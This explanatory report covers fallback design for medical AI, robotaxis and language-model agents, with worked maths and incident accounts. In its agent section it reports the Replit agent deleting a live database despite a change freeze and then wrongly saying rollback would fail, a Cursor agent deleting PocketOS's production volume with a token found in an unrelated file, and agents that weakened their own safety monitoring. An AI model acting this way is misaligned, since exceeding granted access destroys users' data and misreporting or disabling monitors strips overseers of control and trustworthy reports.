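The doctors may have come to rely on the marks and searched less thoroughly without them. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. The new patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have shown whether they hurried.

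One of the study's own results also fits a change in patients or workload. With AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, compared with 28.4 per cent before they had AI. The difference was not statistically significant, but a loss of unaided skill would not by itself explain why examinations with AI did no better than the earlier ones without it. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. Three of the researchers described the work as hypothesis-generating in their reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other correspondents.

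Two other studies found no loss of skill. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The Norwegian study counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

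| Study | When doctors worked without AI | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI arrived, then on AI-free days | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Okumura and colleagues | In rooms without AI, over three years | Did not decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Before AI arrived, then after its removal | 28.3% and 27.2%, no significant change |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | Before AI arrived, then after its removal | 31.9% and 36.3%, no significant change |

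Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be real but temporary, because the doctors in their own study had stopped using AI and could have recovered. The Polish situation is more relevant to a fallback, since an outage affects people who were using the software the day before. The Japanese doctors were also still using AI on other patients, so that study is the better counter-evidence, although three more years of experience could have hidden some loss of skill. The Norwegian result does not rule out a moderate decline, because its margin of error for experienced doctors extends down to a detection rate of about 23 per cent.

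*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter in the journal that published the Japanese study, notes that doctors in that study found more than twice as many invasive cancers without AI as with it, and suggests that the software may draw attention to trivial growths. If so, doctors could miss more of the serious growths while their detection rate held steady. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. AI in colonoscopy may cause a lasting loss of skill, but this has not been proven.

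Even if the loss seen in Poland is real, AI could still be worthwhile. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent, a gain of 8 points. If doctors' detection rate is 6 points lower than it was before AI whenever the AI is off, average detection still improves as long as AI is on for more than 6 / (6 + 8), or 43 per cent, of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may have lost skill by using AI on other patients. Average performance is also a better measure for bowel screening than for aviation, where one failed takeover can kill everyone on board.

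### Making a human fallback work

People are still useful as a fallback because they can deal with situations that no designer foresaw. In 1962, a wrongly wired alarm at Volk Field signalled nuclear-armed interceptors to take off, and an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. If Kohli's estimate is right, people's mistakes also differ from one another more than language models' do. People's mistakes differ from those of the machine they are checking, whereas a second model trained on similar text is more likely to make the same ones.

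Companies should plan staffing for the worst plausible hour rather than the average day. A company can test its plan by replaying a past surge at several times its original size and measuring how long requests wait for an answer. It can also train other employees to answer simple requests in an emergency. Waymo says that more than 100 in-house specialists are available around the clock for its most serious incidents, but they would shorten a queue like December's only if they can do a remote assistant's job.

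Workloads need an automatic limit. A robotaxi company, for example, could stop accepting new trips once the queue reaches a set length. People who approve the work of AI systems need a limit too. If a proper review takes three minutes, one person can do 20 an hour. If a manager assigns 60, the reviewer can keep up only by approving things unread. Work beyond the limit should wait, or the system should propose less of it.

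Drills show whether the people, the telephone line and the override work together. Koopman has urged Waymo to hold mock disasters and invite city officials. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and Smith proposed in October 2025, two months before the San Francisco blackout, that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies. A useful drill would flood the hotline and the remote assistants at the same time, since the blackout overloaded both. Drills should also vary the emergency so that the company doesn't learn to handle only the most recent one.

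To preserve skill, van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it. Without separate records, good results with AI can hide a decline in unaided skill until the software fails. If AI adds 8 points to the detection rate, switching it off for one patient examination in ten lowers the average by 0.8 points. Simulators and recorded examinations avoid this loss, but as Bainbridge noted, simulators can't be programmed with faults that nobody has anticipated.

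Better staffing and training cannot make a person react in a fifth of a second. When time is that short, the machine has to reach a safe state without help, and the person's job starts afterwards.

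## Fallback design for vehicles and other machines

When nobody has time to intervene, a machine needs a fallback that is more trustworthy than the software it replaces. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described one such design, *Simplex*, in his 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Simplex pairs a high-performance controller that is too complex to verify with a simple one that engineers can prove safe. Crenshaw (2008), whose thesis committee Sha chaired, writes that the system keeps the safety of the simple controller while gaining the features of the complex one.

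### How Simplex works

Sha illustrated the idea with a program that sorts a list. A fast but unproven component sorts the list first, and a simple test checks the result. If the result is wrong, the program uses bubble sort, which is slow but simple enough to prove correct. The final list is correct no matter how badly the fast component performs, even if a person replaces that component.

A car can't check the result in this way, because by then it may have crashed. The check has to come before each command takes effect, and it concerns the *recoverable region*. This is the set of states (positions, speeds and so on) from which the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. Many times a second, a monitor predicts the state that the complex controller's next command would lead to. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022)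 gives the switching rule as a formula, which in words is:

- if the predicted state is inside the recoverable region, use the complex controller's command
- otherwise, use the backup controller's command

Suppose the machine starts inside the region. If the next command would keep it there, the backup can still rescue it at the next check. If the command would take it outside, the backup takes over while the machine is still inside and can keep it safe from there. The complex controller can therefore make any mistake without causing an accident, as long as the monitor's predictions are right and the backup works as proved.

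*Runtime assurance* is the broader field that grew out of Simplex. Some of its designs adjust the complex controller's command gradually instead of switching to another controller. Others do not require a backup that engineers have verified in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that the monitor can simulate the backup while the machine is running, and that the machine can return at any time to the last path the simulation found safe.

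The same paper gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps US fighter jets from hitting the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up. The pilot takes the place of the complex controller, as the person does in Sha's sorting example. An aircraft has no safe state in mid-air, so its backup has to keep it flying.

### A worked example

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. Its backup controller only brakes in a straight line, at 5 m/s², and half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking. With speed v, delay τ and braking a, the car needs a clear distance of

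vτ + v² / 2a = 15 × 0.5 + 15² / (2 × 5) = 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres

The recoverable region contains every combination of speed and clear distance that satisfies this formula, so the monitor must switch while at least 30 metres are clear. If the monitor runs ten times a second, the car covers 1.5 metres between checks. The monitor must then switch as soon as it measures less than 31.5 metres, because fewer than 30 would be left at the next check.

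The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers in the formula. The table shows what happens if the switch comes at an apparent 30 metres but one of the numbers is wrong.

| Error | Shortfall in distance | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | The car stops in time |
| The sensor overestimates the distance by 2 m | 2 m | 4.5 m/s (16 km/h) |
| The monitor reacts 0.2 seconds late | 3 m | 5.5 m/s (20 km/h) |
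| The car is really travelling at 16 m/s | 3.6 m | 6 m/s (22 km/h) |
| A wet road reduces braking to 3 m/s² | 15 m | 9.5 m/s (34 km/h) |

A designer can allow for such errors by switching earlier. Allowing for the sensor, timing and speed errors together raises the distance from 30 to about 39 metres, and a wet road raises it to about 56. The car then has to drive more slowly or leave longer gaps, even when every sensor is working perfectly.

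A weak backup restricts the complex controller in the same way. If the backup could brake at only 3 m/s², a car with 30 metres clear would have to slow to 12 m/s, however well its main software drove. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, try to loosen this limit for mobile robots. They use several verified backups and calculate the recoverable region for current conditions as the robot runs. In their tests, the design stayed safe under deliberately introduced faults and protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitating examples.

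No margin protects against an obstacle that appears inside the stopping distance. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, the example car will still be moving at 10 m/s when it reaches that point. To prevent this, a monitor has to treat the gap between two parked vans as a place where somebody might appear, and keep the car slow enough to stop.

### What the monitor and the controller must not share

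The monitor needs its own way of measuring the clear distance. If it takes the distance from the complex controller's model of the road, it will miss any pedestrian the controller has missed. This would be a common-cause failure, and no proof about the backup's braking would prevent it.

One remedy is a separate sensor that measures the distance to any solid object without classifying it. Uber's test car kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg before it hit her. A distance measurement would not have depended on that classification, though it might have caused more false alarms.

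The monitor and the backup also need a separate computer and power supply, so that a crash of the main computer doesn't disable them. They should not rely on the main software to pass their commands to the brakes, or on a connection to a data centre if they are meant to handle the loss of that connection. The main and backup controllers usually act through the same wheels, so engineers also have to build redundancy into the brakes and steering.

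### How vehicle rules define a safe stop

For automated road vehicles, the fallback normally ends in a minimal risk condition. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the driving that brings the vehicle to that condition.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies these terms to fully automated vehicles. A vehicle must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when a failure prevents it from driving or when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for. It must stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s² unless the failure is severe. The car in the example would need about 36 metres to stop at that rate. A vehicle may leave the minimal risk condition only after its own checks, a human operator or both have confirmed that the cause is gone.

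*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated parking, including a maximum speed of 30 km/h. A car that detects damage or misuse must go directly to the minimal risk condition. This response is easier to justify in a car park, where traffic is slow, than on a motorway.

In June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonisation of Vehicle Regulations voted for identical rules on automated driving under two treaties, from 1958 and 1998. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reports that the major car markets all supported the rules and that officials expect them to enter into force in January 2027. The headline calls the rules adopted, but those under the 1958 treaty still had one legal step left and were not yet in force in early December. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, draft Regulation No. 185 will count as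 adopted unless more than a fifth of that treaty's parties object within six months.

The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 treaty, under which each country decides how to bring the rules into its own law. A country may adopt all or part of the rules, or give its reasons for not doing so, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), a notice from the US road safety regulator.

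The UN rules establish when a vehicle must reach what they call a *mitigated risk condition*, but not how or where. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, lists stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking space as possible outcomes. This flexibility makes sense because the best available place depends on what has failed, but it means that a car parked in a bay and a car stopped in the fast lane both count as having reached the condition.

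In April, SAE, an engineers' standards organisation, noted in *ADS* (2026) that the text would require manufacturers to report a vehicle that failed to reach the condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other traffic on the way. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that vehicles must aim for a safe location whether or not they have a person to fall back on.

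### The Cruise pull-over

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) and stopped with a rear wheel on her legs. She survived with severe injuries.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), the self-driving safety expert Philip Koopman analyses the crash using an outside investigation that Cruise had commissioned. He explains that the car was trying to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over. Its software had lost track of the pedestrian and did not detect her under the car. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor collision with another vehicle, because it would have cleared the lane.

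In Simplex terms, the car was outside the region from which it could safely pull over, but its software had no record of the one fact that made pulling over unsafe. The fallback relied on the same faulty information about the road as the normal driving software. Even a simple, well-tested manoeuvre can be dangerous if the system chooses it based on wrong information.

The contractors who assisted the cars remotely seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Koopman argues in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) that Cruise could have avoided the dragging by having the car wait for remote confirmation before moving. Cruise failed to tell regulators about the dragging at first, and California suspended its driverless permits later that month. In November Cruise recalled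 950 cars to update their collision software so that they would stay still when pulling over was the wrong response.

The EU regulation might not have prevented this. After an accident, a vehicle must aim to stop and then aim to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which is roughly what the Cruise car did. It must not resume normal operation until it has been confirmed safe, but pulling over is arguably part of the fallback rather than normal operation. The car's own checks can also provide the confirmation, and a car that has lost track of a pedestrian could pass them.

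A better rule would keep the car still after any possible collision with a person until someone has looked at the scene through its cameras. This could leave the car blocking a lane or, in rare cases, standing on a railway crossing. But collisions with people are rare, so a company could have its staff check these scenes before handling any other requests.

### The Wuhan stoppage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic across the city of Wuhan. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page for Baidu reports that at least 100 cars were affected, some on elevated roads. Police said nobody was injured. A later commentary on the Phoenix news site (凤凰网), *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), puts the number at 80 to 100 and reports several rear-end collisions.

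Some passengers got help more easily than others. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) includes the account of a passenger who saw a message promising help in five minutes. After ten, the passenger pressed the emergency button, reached an employee within seconds, and got out. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) cites another passenger, who reported that the emergency button kept disconnecting and that it took more than 20 calls to reach customer service. The Phoenix commentary describes a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours.

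The official explanation is very general. Other accounts are more specific but have weaker support.

| Explanation | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A system failure | Wuhan traffic police | Official, but preliminary |
| A network failure | A Baidu employee, as a passenger recalled the call | Unconfirmed |
| A failure in Baidu's cloud system | News reports | Unconfirmed |
| Lost contact with the cloud, which made the cars stop where they were | The Phoenix commentary, which names no source | Unconfirmed |
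| An unexpected event that triggered a safety self-check | An unnamed industry insider | Speculation |

These explanations are compatible, but they may not be independent of one another. A shared network or cloud fault would explain why so many cars stopped together. Wuhan's transport bureau said on 2 April that it was investigating and would publish the results. Baidu had not disclosed the cause by 5 September, according to FintecDaily.

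Baidu suspended its service throughout Wuhan the day after the stoppage. By early August, people could order its cars again in three districts. FintecDaily describes this as a limited restart, mostly on quieter roads outside the centre, and some users there found no cars available.

Press reports also link the stoppage to a national pause in new permits. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) describes a suspension of several months that had ended by 23 July. In *Robotaxis en Chine*, Tessier (2026) attributes the freeze to the Baidu incident and treats a new test licence for Momenta as a sign that the freeze was ending. Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026) confirms the licence and reports that Shenzhen had recently revised its testing rules. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*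 (2026) reports that in October the carmaker Xpeng received permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou and a Volkswagen joint venture received a road-test licence in Hefei.

The new licences show that permitting had resumed, but they aren't evidence that anyone had found or fixed the fault in Wuhan. The pause isn't evidence of any particular cause either, since regulators could reasonably have stopped issuing permits because they didn't know what had gone wrong.

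A draft national standard addresses the suspected cause more directly. According to the Phoenix commentary, drafters finished a mandatory text on 16 June and sent it for approval. The standard would require a car to respond reasonably using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The requirement would be useful even if the fault in Wuhan turns out to have been something else.

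### A stopped car and a stopped fleet

A stationary car can't run anybody over, but approaching drivers may hit it if they can't stop in time. A driver travelling at 20 m/s who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 70 metres to stop. On a curved elevated road at night, the driver may not see a stationary car from that far away.

Whether a damaged car should stop at once or keep going to a better place depends on how risky each choice is and how long the risk lasts. Let r be the risk of an accident per minute and t the number of minutes. Continuing is safer when

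r(driving) × t(driving) < r(standing) × t(standing)

If a car needs one minute to reach a parking space but would otherwise stand in the lane for 30 minutes, continuing is safer unless driving is more than 30 times as risky per minute as standing. After the Cruise collision, driving even a few metres was extremely dangerous because a person was under the car. If the Wuhan cars had lost only their connection, then their sensors and brakes still worked, and driving to the next exit would probably have been much safer than stopping on a ring road.

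The formula treats each car separately, but a shared fault can stop a whole fleet at once, and the cars then take much longer to clear. Suppose a company has five recovery crews, and each crew needs half an hour per car. If 100 cars stop on different days, they block lanes for a total of 50 car-hours. If they all stop together, the crews need ten hours to finish, and the total rises to 525 car-hours. The resulting jams would slow the crews and raise that total further.

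Testing one car at a time will not show a manufacturer what happens if every car in the fleet performs its fallback in the same minute. A regulator could ask for a second assessment that covers this. On SAE's reading of the April draft, a company would not have to report a stoppage like Wuhan's as a failure to reach the required condition, because every car had stopped. Other reporting duties might cover it.

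### Keeping enough function to leave the road

A car should stop in its lane only as the last step of graceful degradation, when it can do nothing better. The table gives a possible sequence of steps.

| What the car has lost | Reasonable fallback |
|---|---|
| Its connection to the company | Accept no new trips and drive to the nearest suitable parking place |
| One sensor of several | Slow down and leave the road at the next exit or wide shoulder |
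| Its main computer | Let a backup computer steer to the shoulder |
| Its steering, or its view of the road | Brake in the lane and switch on the hazard lights |
| Track of a person after a possible collision | Stay still until someone has looked |

The first step requires the car to keep its maps and a list of stopping places on board. The third step needs more equipment. While the main computer is working, it can repeatedly send the backup computer a short path that ends off the road. If the main computer fails, the backup follows the last path it received, which is a way of returning to the most recent safe trajectory. At 15 m/s, gentle braking at 2 m/s² takes 7.5 seconds and 56 metres, so the path can be short. But another car may move into the path in that time, so the backup needs its own simple sensor to brake for it.

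A backup that steers across a lane can handle more situations than one that only brakes, but it is harder to verify. Sha's argument depends on the backup being simple. One compromise is to use several backups, as Jäger and colleagues do, and to keep straight-line braking for when the more capable ones have also failed.

Low speed makes the verification easier. The EU regulation lets an operator ask a stopped vehicle to move to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h, using its remaining functions. At that speed the car in the example can stop in about 1.1 metres, and it covers 100 metres in a minute. Low speed would not have protected the woman under the Cruise car, so the check for people has to come before any movement. An operator's request would also not have helped in Wuhan if the operators could reach the cars only through the connection that had failed. In that case, the cars would have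 needed permission to move by themselves.

Designers can also stop a car from entering places it could not leave after a failure. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends the monitor beyond collision avoidance to check, before accepting a command, whether the vehicle could still pass its remaining checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within its remaining budget. Before a car joins an elevated road, a similar check could establish whether the backup can drive the two kilometres to the end. Airlines have long planned routes this way, with twin-engine airliners restricted to routes that keep them within a certified flying time of a suitable airport, so that they can reach one if an engine fails.

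A fleet operator also has to check the parking places. A hundred cars that all drive to the same small car park will block the street outside it. The operator can assign cars to different parking places in advance and store each car's destination in the car, because it may not be able to assign them during an outage. It can then test the plan by disconnecting a few cars at a quiet hour, with safety drivers on board, and increasing the number until it runs out of parking places or recovery crews.

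## Fallback design for language models and agents

A car in trouble can brake, and everyone nearby can see that it has stopped, but a language model often fails without any visible sign. Its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones and arrive in the same format, so the software around it gets no error message to react to. Giving no answer isn't always safe either, because someone may need one urgently.

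An agent can also do harm by stopping partway through a task. Suppose it is moving a traveller to a later flight. If it cancels the old booking and then stops, the traveller has no seat. If it books the new seat first and then stops, the traveller has two seats and may pay a fee to give one back. Stopping is safe before the agent starts and after it finishes, and the order of the steps determines how much harm stopping in between does. A designer can therefore create safe stopping points by leaving the irreversible steps until last and recording progress so that a person or another program can finish the job.

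The table lists the main fallback designs for language models and agents.

| Design | Trigger | Action | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer | Confidence falls below a threshold | Give no answer, or pass the question to a person | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Routing to another model | A filter flags the request, or the first model is down | Send the request to a different model | The second model may do the job worse without the user noticing |
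| Cutting off a failing service | Errors or delays pass a limit | Stop calling the service for a while | Requests that would have succeeded fail too |
| Limiting what an agent can affect | The agent tries something outside its permissions | Refuse the action | Permissions are often broader than the task needs |
| Requiring reversible actions | The agent deletes, pays or sends something | Delay the final step so that someone can undo it | Nobody may notice before the delay ends |
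| Releasing in stages | A new version is ready | Give it to a few users first | Tests miss faults that nobody measures |
| Rolling back | A new version misbehaves | Restore the old version | Whatever the new version has already done remains |

### Declining to answer

Engineers judge this design by its *coverage*, the share of questions that the system answers, and its *error rate*, the share of those answers that are wrong. Suppose a model would get 100 of 1,000 questions wrong if it answered them all. With a confidence threshold, it answers 800 and gets 24 of those wrong. Coverage falls to 80 per cent and the error rate falls from 10 to 3 per cent. The system withholds 76 wrong answers, but also 124 right ones.

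The best threshold depends on what each outcome costs. If a wrong answer costs W and declining costs D, the system should answer when

probability of a wrong answer < D / W

If passing a question to a member of staff costs £2 and a wrong answer costs £40 on average, the system should pass on any question it has more than a 5 per cent chance of getting wrong.

The rule depends on how well the confidence estimate predicts correctness. If the two were unrelated, withholding 200 answers would leave the error rate at 10 per cent. A developer therefore has to check on real questions that about 95 per cent of the answers with a confidence of 95 per cent are right, and repeat the check after every model update. Asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, because models make many of the same mistakes.

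### Routing to a weaker model

AI companies now use this design for dangerous requests as well as faults. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request to the company's Fable models. Flagged requests about biology or the development of advanced language models usually go to a less capable model, Opus 5, and those about offensive hacking go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back.

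This is a form of graceful degradation, because the user loses the best model on one topic but usually still gets an answer. But the backup meets a lower standard than in a Simplex design. Anthropic accepts the weaker model because it is less able to give dangerous help, not because it has been proved safe.

Fallbacks mostly inconvenience people with harmless questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, which it considered better than delaying the model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in the company's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

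The arrangement also has gaps. There is no fallback for attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning, and the weaker model's own filters may also block a request. The classifiers check the files and web pages that the model reads, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch mid-task. Developers who use Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns status code 200, which normally signals success, with the reason for stopping in a separate field. A program that checks only the status code could treat the block as a finished answer.

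Silent degradation is worse, because a user who doesn't know about it may trust the weakened answer or look for the fault in their own work. Anthropic stated in its launch documents that Fable 5 would, without notifying the user, limit its effectiveness on some requests about developing language models. The programmer Simon Willison recorded that the company apologised after an outcry and made this fallback visible.

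OpenAI has moved in a similar direction. Its *Cyber Safety* describes how classifiers sent suspicious traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the less capable GPT-5.2. At first, only a test version of one tool told users on screen about the switch, although the API's request logs recorded which model had replied. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs an extra check and may let users choose between waiting and using a faster, weaker model.

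### Cutting off a failing service

When a call to a model fails, the simplest response is to try again. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) argues that retrying mostly makes things worse by adding to an overload. If three programs in a chain each make up to three attempts, one user request can become 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests to the last service.

A *circuit breaker* is software that counts failures and stops calling a service once there are too many. After a pause, it lets a few test requests through and resumes normal traffic if they succeed. A breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. If one of a service's ten servers fails and the breaker trips at an error rate of 10 per cent, it also blocks the 90 per cent of requests that would have succeeded. Because a breaker normally counts only errors and timeouts, it won't react to a model that promptly returns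 nonsense.

Once the breaker has tripped, the application must send its requests elsewhere. The easiest option is failover to another copy of the same model. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents into failures of infrastructure, model configuration, operations, and the software that runs the model. It recommends failover as a quick way to recover. Another copy helps when a machine breaks, but not when every copy has the same wrong configuration.

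### What a second provider adds

A model from another company avoids that problem, though it may respond differently to the same instructions, so developers have to test their application with both. How much availability it adds depends on what the two companies share. If two services each work 99.5 per cent of the time and fail independently, at least one works for

1 − 0.005² = 0.999975

or 99.9975 per cent of the time. Now suppose that both need one component, such as a cloud region, that works 99.9 per cent of the time. Whenever that component fails, so do both services.

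| Arrangement | Availability | Downtime in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| One provider | 99.5% | 10.8 hours |
| Two independent providers | 99.9975% | 3 minutes |
| Two providers that share a component | About 99.9% | 2.2 hours |

This is the beta-factor model with a β of 0.2, because the shared component causes a fifth of each service's downtime. Adding a third provider that needed the same component would cut downtime by only about two more minutes.

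The 99.5 per cent availability figure is realistic. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the same figure for Anthropic's API over the 90 days to early September 2026, and 99.94 per cent for OpenAI's. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) reports only about 99.05 per cent for Anthropic's API over the 90 days to late April.

Different providers can also depend on the same component. The Cloudflare outage that disrupted ChatGPT in November 2025 reportedly affected Claude too (SiliconANGLE, *Cloudflare outage briefly takes ChatGPT, Claude and other services offline*, 2025). Regions of one cloud can share a component as well. On 29 May 2026, Azure's OpenAI service returned errors in several regions for more than seven hours because a load-balancing service it relied on was short of memory, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. Switching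 regions might not have helped a customer that day.

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within hours of one another. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but simultaneous outages of all three are unusual. According to the times Notebookcheck lists, OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents overlapped for 78 minutes. At the availability rates the companies publish for ChatGPT and Claude's website, independent outages would overlap for less than three minutes in 90 days on average.

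This comparison is suggestive, but it is based on partial outages during a single morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Some reports blamed an Azure region, but Notebookcheck found no entry in Microsoft's records to support them.

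Google posted no outage notice for Gemini that day, so Gemini would have been the best backup. Customers could not have known this in advance, because outsiders can rarely tell which infrastructure two providers share. Customers can ask about it before signing a contract or, as Notebookcheck suggests, keep a small model on their own hardware. That model would give worse answers but would work without the internet.

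A provider can also withdraw a model that is working properly. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Forrester's *Total Recall* says the suspension was unlikely to affect businesses substantially, because most had not yet built the new models into their products. But it warns that relying on a single source for an advanced model is now a continuity risk.

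### Two deleted databases

Switching to another provider does not help if an agent has destroyed the data. In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had put a freeze on all changes, but the agent could still make them.

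The agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered the data. According to The Stack, Replit had already explained in its user instructions that a rollback reversed database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent that caused the damage, he might not have tried the rollback. Operators need recovery instructions that don't depend on the agent. Replit afterwards separated test databases from live ones automatically and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

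A more serious deletion occurred on 24 April 2026 (AI Incident Database, *PocketOS*). PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for reservations and payments. Its founder, Crane, describes the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in a test environment when a login failed. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed deletions. The agent deleted the volume, which held the live database, in nine seconds.

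The next morning, rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping firms reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), confirms the deletion and the overly broad token. The two accounts differ on other points.

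| | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | Stored in the deleted volume and lost with it | The deletion made them look unavailable, and separate disaster backups existed off site |
| Access tokens | Nobody could restrict them | Narrower ones existed, but the choice was not obvious |
| Data | Three months of records gone | All recovered |

The accounts differ on the data mostly because Crane wrote about 30 hours after the deletion, before Railway had recovered anything. Tom's Hardware (2026) quotes Crane's 27 April message confirming the recovery. Crane also published the agent's "confession" that it had broken its safety rules. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as Anthropic learned from Mythos 5. The command and the token are much better evidence, and Railway confirms both.

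A token that covered only web addresses would have prevented the deletion, even though the agent disregarded its instructions. A delay would have made the deletion harmless. Railway offered this fallback on its website, where users had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but the older API that the agent used deleted volumes immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

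Crane noticed within minutes, so 48 hours would have been plenty, though it might be too short for records that a company opens once a month. The off-site backup eventually saved the data, but rental firms couldn't wait three days for it. A company should therefore measure how long a full restoration takes, as well as how old its latest backup is.

The agent's credentials should not give it access to backups, logs or monitors. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. For agents that do security work, OpenAI advises developers to enforce file and network limits independently, pause risky changes for human approval, and fail closed when nobody is available to review them.

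### A refund agent that steps down

An invented example shows how these designs fit together. An AI agent handles a shop's refund requests, which arrive at 200 an hour and average £30 each. When something goes wrong, the shop takes away the agent's powers in steps.

| Step | How the shop decides refunds | What it needs | When it steps down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting | The agent pays up to £100 per request | Model, order records, payment system | Payments reach £8,000 in an hour, or staff reject too many decisions in a daily sample |
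| Drafting | The agent proposes and a person approves | The same, plus staff | The model fails, or 480 drafts are waiting |
| Fixed rules | A short program pays small refunds on goods returned within 30 days, and staff decide the rest | Order records, payment system, staff | The records or the payment system fail |
| Off | Customers fill in a form and receive a date for an answer | A web form | |

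The shop should skip any step that needs whatever has failed. If the model's provider is down, the agent can't draft either, so the shop goes straight to fixed rules.

Drafting can last only a few hours at this volume. Three reviewers who spend three minutes on each draft can approve 60 an hour, so the queue grows by 140 an hour and reaches 480 in about three and a half hours. If the fixed rules settle three-quarters of requests, staff have only 50 an hour to handle and can keep up indefinitely. The rules can also settle about 360 of the 480 waiting drafts. Staff can use their spare capacity of 10 an hour to clear the other 120 in about 12 hours.

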